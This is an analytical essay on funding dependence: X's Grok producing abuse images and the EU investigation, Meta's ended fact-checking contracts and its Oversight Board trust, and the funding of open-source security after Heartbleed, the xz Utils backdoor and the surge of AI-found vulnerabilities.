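In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found they could get Grok, the platform's built-in AI chatbot, to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that spread on X. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

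X could not solve this problem by matching known images, because a newly generated picture has no fingerprint on file. The better safeguard was to stop Grok from making the pictures. That required engineers with the time to test it and the authority to delay a feature, and both depended on Musk. He joined the trend at first, asking Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini and calling the result "perfect", as Masnick and Bode recount on the technology site Techdirt. After an outcry over the images of children, he said people who used Grok in this way would "suffer consequences".

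Some of X's older enforcement worked. Police arrested several people for using Grok to make abuse images, in some cases after X had reported them to the American clearing house for such material. Victims have sued xAI, the Musk company that developed Grok, and xAI has sued a user. Arrests and lawsuits may deter others, but they come after someone has made the image.

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). X already had good reason to examine those risks. Yet none of the three annual risk reports it has produced under the Digital Services Act assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

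Vergnolle, who has studied the legal and technical links between X and Grok, argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess. X might respond that Grok is a separate service, but her argument is persuasive where users could use Grok within X and publish the results there. If the Commission disagreed with her, a platform could avoid assessing its riskiest features by moving them to a sister company.

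Musk has placed X under xAI and xAI under his rocket company, SpaceX, while keeping control of all three. In November 2026 SpaceX's AI group laid off about 60 people, most of the team behind Grok's image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. It is unclear whether any of them worked on safety, but fewer people who know the tool remain to repair its safeguards.

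An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much while the Commission leaves the existing ones unenforced. By 3 December, the Commission had still not decided the Grok case, more than ten months after opening it. Its order that X preserve documents about Grok expires at the end of the year, according to VOI's *EU Orders X to Keep Grok-Related Documents Until End of 2026*. The Commission will have to extend the order to be sure of keeping the evidence.

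## Meta's fact-checking contracts and its Oversight Board trust

Twitter's new owner could dismiss its moderators. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, paid for two kinds of outside review. Fact-checking organisations under contract with Meta rated the accuracy of posts. The Oversight Board, a panel of experts in law, human rights and journalism, reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post. The board's money is in an irrevocable trust, so Meta cannot take back what it has given the trustees.

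In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. The Oversight Board, which has funding until the end of 2028, criticised the change.

### What the fact-checkers did for Meta

Meta, then called Facebook, launched its fact-checking programme in 2016, after Russia used the platform to influence American voters in that year's election. By January 2025 it was funding more than 90 organisations working in over 60 languages, according to Michigan Public's *Meta built a global fact-checking operation. Will it survive?* (2025).

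Meta suggested possibly false posts to fact-checkers, finding some by searching for keywords during major news events, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2025). The fact-checkers chose which claims to examine by their own editorial standards, did original reporting and rated them. PolitiFact, one of the programme's first partners, says Meta showed posts rated false or misleading to fewer people and notified users who had shared them.

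Meta's software could then put the same label on copies of the post, so one fact-check could affect many posts. Meta reported that 49.34 million items in the European Union carried a fact-checking label in 2025 (cited in Mündges, 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*).

The fact-checkers decided each rating, but Meta controlled which posts it suggested to them, what happened to a post after a bad rating, and the payments. At least two partners, Lead Stories in the United States and Agência Lupa in Brazil, had contracts with Meta for 2025.

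### How much of their income came from Meta

Poynter's International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) sets standards for fact-checkers and surveys its members every year. In 2020, 79% of respondents took part in Meta's programme, according to the IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2023* (2024). By 2025 the share had fallen to 56%. Much of the early decline occurred because the network added members faster than Meta added partners.

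The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2024* (2025) puts Meta's average share of fact-checkers' income at 45.5%, and its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) gives 34.3% for the following year. These averages are hard to compare. The averages for all sources of income add up to 172% in 2024 and 128% in 2025, which would be impossible if each covered the same organisations. Some of them probably leave out organisations that received nothing from that source.

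The surveys also sorted organisations into bands by the share of their income that came from Meta. Based on the midpoint of each band, organisations with any Meta income got about 51% of their income from Meta on average in 2024 and 49% in 2025. Those that kept their contracts were therefore about as dependent as before, and the reported fall of 11 percentage points probably exaggerates how far the field had moved away from Meta.

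In 2025, 34% of fact-checkers got at least three quarters of their income from a single source, whether Meta or another funder. An organisation that dependent on one source has a concentration index of at least 0.56 and an effective number of funders of 1.8 or less.

Fact-checkers already knew of the danger. The IFCN set up a working group on its members' finances in October 2023. Natália Leal, who runs Lupa, said her organisation had expected Meta to leave ever since they began working together, and had planned for it. But she said that some other groups had formed specifically to work with Meta, and that ending the programme would end fact-checking in some regions.

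### The decision of January 2025

Joel Kaplan, Meta's new head of global affairs, announced the end of the company's American fact-checking programme on 7 January 2025. Schenk (2025), a co-founder of Lead Stories, wrote in *Meta Ends Third-Party Fact-Checking Partnership in the U.S.* that Lead Stories first learned of the decision from media reports and a press release. Lead Stories had signed its contract for 2025 two weeks earlier.

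Fox News listed ten American partners that expected to lose their funding, including PolitiFact, Reuters and USA Today. The programme formally ended on 7 April, according to Primicias' *Meta anuncia el fin de su programa de verificación de datos* (2025), so the partners had three months' notice. A newsroom that relied on Meta for half its income and held three months' costs in reserve could have lasted six months after that date without cuts. It is unclear how much Meta paid out on the 2025 contracts.

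Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a video that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and that the programme had contributed to censorship. Meta would instead rely on notes written by users, as X does. On its *Community Notes* page, Meta says it does not think it should be the arbiter of truth and wants to draw on a broader range of voices.

The fact-checkers replied to the charge of censorship by saying that Meta, not they, decided what happened to a post. This is a good answer, but Schenk went too far when he described fact-checking as merely adding information, because Meta also showed a post to far fewer people after a bad rating. If Meta objected to that penalty, it could have dropped it and kept the fact-checkers. Its new notes don't affect how many people see a post.

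The charge of bias is harder to settle. In OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking* (2025), Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact and co-founded the IFCN, said that Zuckerberg knew the partners had signed a code requiring them to be transparent and nonpartisan, and that Meta had always appreciated their independence until the morning of the announcement. In *Meta breaks up with fact-checkers. Here’s how it affects PolitiFact*, Sanders (2025) wrote that she did not recognise the programme Meta described. The code requires members to document their work so that others can repeat it, which lets readers test individual verdicts. But fact-checkers can also be biased in choosing which claims to examine, and repeating one fact-check reveals little about that.

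Others thought Meta had political reasons. The New York Times reported that Zuckerberg decided on the overhaul after meeting Donald Trump, then president-elect, in late November 2024. Michael McConnell, a co-chair of the Oversight Board, speaking for himself, said the decision looked like "buckling to political pressure". Whatever the reason, this was a withdrawal, since Meta was still solvent and under the same management. The quality of the fact-checkers' work may have had little to do with the decision.

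### Closures, layoffs and replacement money

The Duke Reporters' Lab, a research group that counts fact-checking projects worldwide, recorded its largest drop in the number of projects in 2025. Ten projects opened and more than 30 stopped (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*), and the total fell from 464 to 441. In each of the previous two years, openings had roughly matched closures. By June 2026 the total was 437.

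At least one closure was closely tied to the platforms. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, stopped publishing after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025) reports that Check Your Fact, one of the ten American partners, stopped updating in April 2025, the month the programme ended. The Dispatch, another of the ten, promised to continue because it had not started fact-checking for Meta's money. By June 2026 its fact-checking page had carried only one new piece since October, although its editor said it had published fact-checks elsewhere on the site and hoped to restart.

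The end of Meta's American contracts does not explain all of the losses. The number of American projects fell by 6% in 2025, from 65 to 61, and the worldwide number fell by 5%. If that had been the main cause, the number should have fallen much more in the United States than elsewhere. The American government also closed its aid agency, USAID, which had supported media in many poorer countries, and TikTok's share of fact-checkers' income more than halved. PolitiFact (2026) calls Meta's decision a likely contributing factor, which fits this evidence.

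Counting closures also understates the damage, because an organisation can survive by doing less. In the IFCN's surveys, 45% of members lost income in 2025, up from 16% in 2024, and 38% cut full-time staff, up from 15%. Just after Meta's announcement, only 29% had expected to cut staff. By early 2026, 76% called themselves financially vulnerable or in crisis. The true figures may be worse, because organisations that had closed could not answer the survey.

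Staff numbers fell, but audiences grew at 62% of the organisations, mostly through short videos. The members covered fewer topics than the year before.

Most members that lost Meta's money have not found another patron of the same size. The share of income from grants barely changed, at about 46%. Poynter's *IFCN awards $750,000 to 25 fact-checkers navigating a funding crisis* describes grants of $30,000 to each recipient. Such a grant would replace about a quarter of one year's loss for a newsroom with a $250,000 budget that had received half its income from Meta. Only 3% of members had formal agreements with AI companies, which are potential customers for checked facts.

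### The programme outside the United States

The IFCN had expected Meta to end the programme worldwide by 2026. Meta has not done so, but it may end it in much of Latin America. On 9 September 2026 it began testing user-written notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries there. It left the fact-checking contracts in place during the test, but said it would look at "transitioning away" from them once it was confident that the notes worked. Meta says nothing has changed in other countries.

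Meta gave no timeline, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, itself one of Meta's partners in the region. In the United States, the programme ended just three weeks after the first tests. A Latin American newsroom therefore cannot assume its contract will last much longer than the test, and has good reason to start cutting costs or looking for other funders now.

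Meta left out Brazil, its largest market in the region. Its notes already work in Portuguese, so language cannot fully explain the omission. Meta may have expected more resistance there, because Brazil's authorities had pressed it for details of its plans in January 2025 and Brazil's supreme court had briefly banned X in 2024.

Governments have also influenced Meta in Europe. In August 2026, Meta and TikTok agreed to fact-check claims about Spain's border at Ceuta, where a surge in July had left nearly 100 people dead. They agreed under pressure from the European Union, according to *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy* (Stanciuc, 2026). European contracts may therefore last longer than American ones, because ending them would have worse consequences for Meta as long as regulators keep pressing the company.

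Community Notes have not yet replaced the lost fact-checking coverage. Meta says that American users have produced more than 50,000 notes in about a year and a half, roughly a thousandth of the number of items it labelled in the EU in 2025. This comparison overstates fact-checking's advantage, because software applied most of those labels to copies of posts and the EU is a larger market. Mündges argues that users must write and approve a separate note for every copy, but Meta says its system can extend a note to near-identical posts if enough contributors agree. It is fairer to compare the two systems on the same posts, and Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026) cites the publication Indicator's finding that only 3% of Instagram posts debunked by AFP's American bureau had also received a note.

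### The money in the Oversight Board's trust

The Board grew out of Zuckerberg's call for a kind of supreme court to settle hard questions about what belongs on Facebook. Under the charter Facebook published in September 2019, users could appeal a decision first to the company and then to the Board, whose ruling would bind the company even if Zuckerberg disagreed, according to AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019).

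In December 2019 Facebook committed $130 million to a trust that would pay for its Oversight Board's staff, offices and travel. Engadget's *Facebook pledges $130 million for its content oversight board* (2019) reports that the company expected the money to last about six years, which is roughly $22 million a year. The company was still choosing the Board's first members, of whom there could be up to 40, according to Axios' *Facebook spends $130 million to fund content oversight board* (2019). The trust was meant to make the Board financially separate from Facebook, but Facebook had a large say in who would sit on the Board.

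Meta has since added money several times:

| Announced | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 2019 | $130 million |
| July 2022 | $150 million |
| 2024 | At least $30 million a year for three years |
| May 2026 | Undisclosed amount, to fund the Board through 2028 |

Before the latest addition, these commitments came to at least $370 million. The 2024 figure suggests that the Board costs more than the $22 million a year Facebook first planned, though a commitment is only a rough guide to spending. Tolomia (2026) confirms in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* that Meta did not disclose the latest amount, so outsiders cannot work out the size of the trust's reserve.

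The Oversight Board says Meta's contributions to the trust are irrevocable and that trustees can use them only to fund, manage and oversee the Board. Zuckerberg could not take the money back or divert it to another project if a ruling offended him. Members and staff can count on their pay for as long as the trust has funds.

This protection covers only money that Meta has already handed over. Meta paid the $150 million of 2022 into the trust, but it only promised to pay at least $30 million in each of three years, so part of that money stays with Meta until it is due. Unless the promise is legally binding, Meta could break it. Grantees of the FTX Future Fund likewise found that they couldn't rely on an award until the money arrived.

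### What the Board can make Meta do

The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up an AI-generated video of a British politician after finding that the video contained hate speech against refugees.

Meta has to respond to the Oversight Board's recommendations on wider policy but does not have to follow them, according to Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022). Meta's decision in January 2025 to stop paying American fact-checkers was a matter of policy, not a dispute over one post, so the Board could not block it with a ruling. The Board urged Meta to consider the "potential adverse effects" of the changes, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, but Meta did not have to bring the American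 programme back.

Meta has taken some of the Board's advice. For example, in 2024 it agreed to change how it labels content that AI has generated or altered. The Board publishes a tracker of its recommendations, but the number adopted would be a poor measure of its influence, because it would count a new label and the survival of a worldwide fact-checking programme equally.

Meta followed part of the Board's advice on replacing fact-checkers. In March 2026 the Board warned that user-written notes could not adequately replace professional fact-checking outside the United States, and that they could cause harm in repressive or deeply divided countries. When Meta began its Latin American tests, the Oversight Board (2026) welcomed the decision to test before launching. But it said that some of the 16 countries had the risks it had described, and that it had not received the first report it had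 requested on how Meta would judge those risks.

Meta had also told the Board that notes and fact-checking served two distinct purposes. Meta's public page says it is using notes "instead of relying on third-party fact-checking organizations". The Board pointed out the difference, but it could not make Meta keep both.

The Board also needs Meta's cooperation. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the company had renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases, answer questions about them, consult the Board on policy and respond publicly to its recommendations. The trust cannot buy any of these elsewhere. Users can appeal without a referral from Meta, but the Board would struggle to judge a case if Meta stopped explaining its decisions, and a ruling takes effect only when Meta acts on it. Similarly, METR and the other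 evaluators of AI companies can pay their own staff but rely on the companies for access.

### What the trust bought

The trust gives the Board more time to adjust to losing Meta's money than American fact-checkers had. They had three months between the announcement and the end of the programme. In December 2026 the Board has about two years of funding left, so if Meta ended its contributions now, the trust should still be able to pay the staff while they looked for another patron or wound up their work.

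It also made criticism safer. McConnell could accuse Zuckerberg of apparently giving in to Trump, and the Board's existing funds would not be at risk. On 5 June 2026, about a week after the latest top-up, MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reported that the Board had raised serious questions about how Meta bans accounts. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reported that in October the Board criticised Meta for removing posts linked to the "No Kings" protests against Trump and to Brazil's election. Meta blamed technical faults for the removals.

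Criticism soon after Meta adds money to the Board's trust is weak evidence of independence, because that is when the Board has the least to lose. The Board's March warning about fact-checking is better evidence, because it came about two months before Meta announced the new money, when the Board had more reason to avoid a quarrel, and Meta paid anyway. Still, outsiders cannot see what the Board chose not to say, and Meta may tolerate criticism more readily when it is free to ignore the advice.

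Fact-checkers, including some still under contract, also criticised Meta openly. In September 2026, while AFP was still working for Meta in Latin America, its global news director said that notes and fact-checking should be used together. So fact-checkers on yearly contracts don't always stay silent. But AFP is a large agency with many other customers, and a small newsroom that gets most of its income from Meta would take a much bigger risk by criticising it.

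A trust would have protected the fact-checkers' salaries but not their effect on Meta's platforms, because Meta could still have stopped suggesting posts to them and ignored their ratings. They could have kept publishing fact-checks on their own websites, which would have mattered a lot to the newsrooms that instead cut staff. The Board could do less without Meta's cooperation, because it mainly reviews Meta's decisions. Carozza wrote that the Board would share its lessons with AI developers, but he did not name any that had agreed to pay for its work or accept its rulings.

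Trusts are also harder for a patron to accept. To give a newsroom $100,000 a year for six years, Meta would have to put about $600,000 into a trust at the start, ignoring interest, and could not recover the money if the newsroom did poor work. With a yearly contract, it risks only $100,000 at a time. A company that wants the freedom to change its mind will prefer contracts, and a recipient that needs protection from such changes will seldom have the bargaining power to insist on a trust.

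The Board's own protection weakens as the money runs down. Meta chooses whether to make each top-up, whereas the law would oblige it to pay a levy. If Meta has not renewed by the middle of 2028, the Board could have only about six months of secured funding left. The trustees could make the money last longer by building a reserve or cutting costs early, but a smaller Board would hear fewer cases.

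## OpenSSL and xz Utils: critical software kept up by one or two people

Meta paid for the outside reviewers whose contracts it later ended, but most companies that relied on the open-source programs OpenSSL and xz Utils paid nothing for them. Both programs depended on a few people's spare time.

OpenSSL encrypts data sent between computers, such as a password typed into a website. By 2014, public web servers and more than a billion phones and other mobile devices relied on it for security, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020). xz Utils compresses files to save space. Almost every version of the Linux operating system includes it, and *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 packages for Debian and Ubuntu, two popular versions of Linux, used it.

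### What OpenSSL's income paid for

On 7 April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read fragments of a server's memory, possibly including passwords or encryption keys. The flaw was an accidental programming error that nobody had caught earlier.

MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?* reports that OpenSSL had 11 developers, who donated much of their time, and that only one worked on it full-time. The project had received $2,000 in donations the year before, which LinuxInsider confirms was typical. ACM Queue calculated that this would pay for about 20 hours of a good programmer's time, for a codebase of more than half a million lines.

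A foundation that handled OpenSSL's business also sold consulting and support, though it never took in more than $1 million a year. According to an article circulated on the BreachExchange mailing list, most of this income came from customers who wanted particular features, and none of it paid for reviewing or auditing the code. More income of this kind might not have prevented Heartbleed, because every new feature gave the developers more code to check.

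The foundation's president, Steve Marquess, wanted at least six full-time developers who did not have to chase commercial work. He told CACM that letting anyone read the code doesn't help if nobody has the time or inclination to look, although supporters of open source often argue that someone will notice the mistakes.

OpenSSL's funding shortage fits Olson's theory of collective action. The software had many large users, but none had much more at stake than the others, so each could wait for another to pay.

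### The Core Infrastructure Initiative

Heartbleed made delaying funding look riskier. Individuals responded first, but donations in the first days totaled only about $9,000, according to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*. On 24 April the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative with money from technology companies. By the end of May the initiative had $5.4 million, according to Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014).

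DBTA's *Core Infrastructure Initiative Prioritizes Critical Open Source Projects* lists 17 companies among the backers, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Huawei. Their contributions averaged about $320,000 each, so the initiative could have survived the loss of any one of them. But the Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry’s collective response* explains that the companies pooled their money and that a steering group of backers, developers and others oversaw it. A project that wanted support from the pool therefore still had to satisfy one funder.

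OpenSSL was among the first three projects the initiative supported. It received funding for two full-time developers and an outside audit. The initiative did not disclose how much each project got, according to eWeek's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed*.

By March 2015, OpenSSL had four full-time developers, up from one. Marquess told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that two had three-year fellowships from the Linux Foundation, and that donations and commercial income paid for the other two. The developers could now work on what the software needed instead of what brought in revenue.

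*The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* measured how OpenSSL changed after Heartbleed. By the end of 2016, developers were making three times as many changes to the code each month as before. They had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities and made the code much less complex. The project had also earned a badge for good development practices, though this is weaker evidence because the initiative that ran the badge scheme was also paying two of the developers.

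The 91 vulnerabilities do not mean that OpenSSL had become less secure. As the study points out, a project may have few known flaws because no one is looking for them. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the money, since Heartbleed also brought attention, and Marquess acknowledged that outsiders were now searching the code for problems. But the funding probably accounts for much of it, because someone had to deal with what they found, and volunteers with day jobs would have struggled to triple their output for two years.

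This money came only after a disaster. ACM Queue complained at the time that "IT security is a game you can win only by losing first". xz Utils had not yet had a disaster.

### How a stranger took over xz Utils

Lasse Collin had worked on xz Utils and its predecessor since 2005. By 2021 he was maintaining it alone, as an unpaid hobby.

Late that year someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful improvements. In April 2022 another account, Jigar Kumar, started complaining that Collin was too slow to accept them. Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem* quotes one of its messages: "progress will not happen until there is new maintainer". Other accounts joined in and questioned whether Collin could look after the project. They were probably fakes run by the same attacker, whose identity remains unknown.

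By December 2022, about eight months after Kumar's first complaint, Jia Tan was accepting changes to the code without Collin, according to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024). Jia Tan then moved the project to the code-hosting site GitHub and replaced Collin as the contact for a service that scans open-source software for flaws. In January 2024, Jia Tan gained control of the project's web pages, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). The next month, more than two years after the first contributions, Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that ran it.

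Collin had little reason to suspect Jia Tan, who had written over 500 patches for several projects. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) found malicious code in only eight of the changes made to xz Utils, and the rest looked like the work of an enthusiastic volunteer.

Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident and announced it on 29 March 2024, according to 404 Media's *The Xz Backdoor Highlights the Vulnerability of Open Source Software*. It had reached a recent release of Fedora, another version of Linux, but not most others. An official at the American cybersecurity agency CISA later said the agency knew of no break-ins that had used the backdoor.

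In a statement that circulated with Groh's *xz incident shows the need for structural change* (2024), Collin wrote that only he had access to the project's main website and the original copies of the code. He said Jia Tan had controlled only what was on GitHub, including one section of the site. Techdirt describes the attacker as having won ownership of the project's website, which overstates what Collin lost. GitHub suspended both accounts after the discovery and restored Collin's on 2 April, so for a few days the person who knew the software best could not use the project's main workspace.

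### Whether money would have prevented the takeover

Collin needed help, and the attacker offered it. Supporters of more funding argue that paying him would have made him less vulnerable. In DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor*, a discussion among five specialists, Stewart Scott of the Atlantic Council said that overworked maintainers have less time to vet newcomers and stronger reasons to accept them. If Collin had been able to work on xz Utils full-time, he might have cleared the waiting patches, which would have removed the excuse for the complaints. Optimized by Otto's *Heartbleed and XZ backdoor learnings* goes further and attributes both incidents to a lack of basic funding for maintenance.

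But the two projects lacked different things. OpenSSL already had a group of developers who trusted one another and needed paid time, which companies could fund. xz Utils lacked a second person whom Collin had good reason to trust. A funder looking to hire one in 2022 might well have chosen Jia Tan, who was already doing the work well. A contract would have required a legal name and a bank account, which might have deterred the attacker, but anyone prepared to spend two years on the deception could probably have supplied both.

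Employers can run background checks on staff with access to sensitive systems. Christopher Robinson, then at Intel, said in the same discussion that open-source developers would not accept such checks and could not afford them. Aeva Black of CISA advised maintainers to be wary of strangers who seem too eager for control. Being wary costs nothing, but it would turn away some of the honest volunteers these projects badly need.

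Even people who distribute this kind of money are cautious about what it can do. Adriana Groh, who runs Germany's public fund for open-source infrastructure, called financial support a good first step, but also cited a shortage of new and experienced contributors and a lack of recognition as problems. Her colleague Fiona Krakenbürger told DFRLab that money was "not a silver bullet" but part of the solution.

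Pay would therefore have made the takeover harder, but not impossible. It would have helped most if it had started before Collin was exhausted and supported two or three reviewers who already knew one another. A salary for Collin alone would have left xz Utils just as dependent on one person.

### Germany's public fund

Groh's fund, the Sovereign Tech Fund, made its first investments in 2022 with money from the German economy ministry. In 2024 it became part of a new Sovereign Tech Agency, which also offers fellowships to maintainers. Groh and Krakenbürger's *The Sovereign Tech Fund* reports that the fund had by then invested over €23.5 million in more than 60 technologies, or about €390,000 each. heise online's *More than funding* reports that the fund received 500 applications worth €114 million, nearly five times what it had made available.

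Accounts of its budget disagree:

| Year | European Commission page | Encyclopedia article |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | no figure | €13 million |
| 2023 | €11.5 million | about €22 million |
| 2024 | €17 million | up to €16 million |

The first column comes from Interoperable Europe, a European Commission site, and the second from a copy of Wikipedia's article *Sovereign Tech Agency*. Wikipedia's figures add up to €51 million, more than twice what the fund had invested by late 2024. The Commission's figures look more plausible, although staff and other programmes would explain some of the gap.

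Parliament's budget committee approved almost €29 million in total for 2025, about €4 million more than the cabinet had proposed, according to heise online's *Budget 2025*. The fund's share rose from €15 million to about €18.4 million.

A public fund can pay for software that no single company wants to adopt, and it has no product to promote, but it is still a single patron. The German agency can spread its money over 60 projects, but it gets almost all of that money from one government, and the vote that raised its budget could have gone the other way. The coalition behind that increase has since left office. After the next government's first 100 days, an industry association complained that ZenDiS, a separate public body for open-source software, was getting €2.6 million when it needed at least €30 million a year, according to heise online's *No digital sovereignty without open source,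 warns OSBA*.

In *Ein Europäischer Sovereign Tech Fund* (January 2026), Felix Reda, who works on policy at GitHub, proposed a European fund on the German model. If the fund worked alongside the German agency, a project that lost support in a German budget dispute could apply to another public funder, but projects would still have only one if Germany treated the fund as a replacement.

The agency's funding is also time-limited and tied to specific problems. That makes it easier to check what the money bought, but maintainers still have to find another income when their contracts end. Unlike the measurements of OpenSSL, the agency's published totals cover only the amount of funding and the number of technologies supported, so they don't show whether the software became safer.

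### Alpha-Omega and the AI companies

The Linux Foundation now supports open-source security mainly through two bodies, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation. In March 2026 it announced $12.5 million for them from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. GitHub belongs to Microsoft and Google DeepMind to Google's parent company, so the money comes from five independent donors. All five have large AI businesses, so a slump in the industry could reduce their donations at the same time.

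Alpha-Omega funds security engineers who work inside open-source communities. The programme began in May 2026, and Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* lists 26 engineers across 11 communities, including the Linux kernel and the programming languages Rust and PHP. The engineers check reports of flaws and help maintainers fix the real ones. Alpha-Omega provides the money, but an organisation from each community hires the engineer. This partly answers sceptics' concerns about newcomers after xz Utils, because people who know the community choose the engineer. The arrangement is less useful to a small project that has no organisation behind it.

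Early results are encouraging but incomplete. The team behind Drupal, a system for building websites, issued 256 security advisories in the five months to the end of October 2026, more than in the previous two and a half years. As with OpenSSL, the higher count probably means more people were looking for flaws and fixing them. Alpha-Omega projects that its engineers will validate, sort or fix about 7,300 findings in six months, but it extrapolated this figure from two-week surveys and did not say how many would be fixes.

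Alpha-Omega has renewed the programme once. The engineers' contracts last six months, whereas OpenSSL's fellowships lasted three years. An engineer can clear a backlog in six months, but may leave before a tired maintainer is ready to trust them with the project.

The remedies differ most in how long they last and how well anyone has measured them:

| Remedy | Amount | Terms | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
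| Core Infrastructure Initiative | $5.4 million by May 2014 | Three-year fellowships at OpenSSL | Monthly code changes tripled; 91 vulnerabilities fixed |
| Sovereign Tech Fund | Over €23.5 million by late 2024 | Time-limited work on specific problems | More than 60 technologies supported |
| Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation | $12.5 million announced in March 2026 | Engineers engaged for six months at a time | 26 engineers in 11 communities |
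| Anthropic's direct help | Free scans and use of its models | Maintainers must apply and qualify | Many flaws found, far fewer fixed |

### When AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

Much of the new corporate money is meant to help with a problem that the donors' own products have made worse. In 2025, maintainers complained mostly about worthless AI-written reports. These reports led Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, to end its cash rewards for bug reports in January 2026. Within months, many of the reports were good, but maintainers were getting too many of them. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said in May that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault,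 2026) reports that OpenSSL's security inbox was getting about 70 messages a month by August, up from about nine.

The best figures come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. It gave about 50 partners access to a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, and Anthropic used the same model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that flaws had become harder to check, report and fix than to find, and that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

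By 2 November, Anthropic had counted 37,966 possible flaws and listed 7,349 of them in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck removed duplicates and withdrawn reports and found 217 flaws marked as fixed, 4,866 reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, and 193 not yet reported. On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

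That is probably too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's dashboard, which counted 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported to 680 projects, or about 12%. The dashboard includes patches from maintainers who never replied to Anthropic's report. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, relied on the ledger for its most striking claim, that only 15 more flaws were fixed between September and November. The dashboard's count rose by 208 over roughly the same period, from the 421 noted in September by Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

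Even so, the backlog grew quickly. The number of reported flaws in the ledger, fixed or not, rose by about 2,800 between the two dates, or roughly 13 for every new patch. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so some of those reports may have reached maintainers earlier.

Some of the reported flaws will turn out to be harmless. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical in severity and maintainers only 51.3%, according to Garrity. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) could trace 442 Anthropic discoveries in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of known flaws, and attackers had used just two of them. But maintainers still have to read each report to find out whether it can wait.

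Anthropic has also had trouble checking so many findings. By October it had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). It responded by launching a free scanner that sends unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for them. In *OSS Scanner*, Anthropic recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so a volunteer in Collin's position would gain little from it.

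The scanner moves work from Anthropic to the maintainers. Stenberg received 45 reports, which VulnCheck attributes to the scanner. Of the 34 he had published by early November, he had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity, and had yet to decide on nine. Anthropic's dashboard lists a much higher share of findings as valid, 94.2%, but this covers only those that outside security firms had checked.

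Checking AI findings before reporting them greatly reduces the load on maintainers. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). KIberblick, which runs a small scanning service, says it checked and reported 120 flaws, 80% of which maintainers have fixed. KIberblick has an interest in the comparison and may have picked easier projects, but Anthropic names the same bottleneck.

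Paid staff also make a difference. In May, Anthropic reported that companies using one of its models on their own code had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many of those reports were recent, but Anthropic also noted that the companies were fixing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

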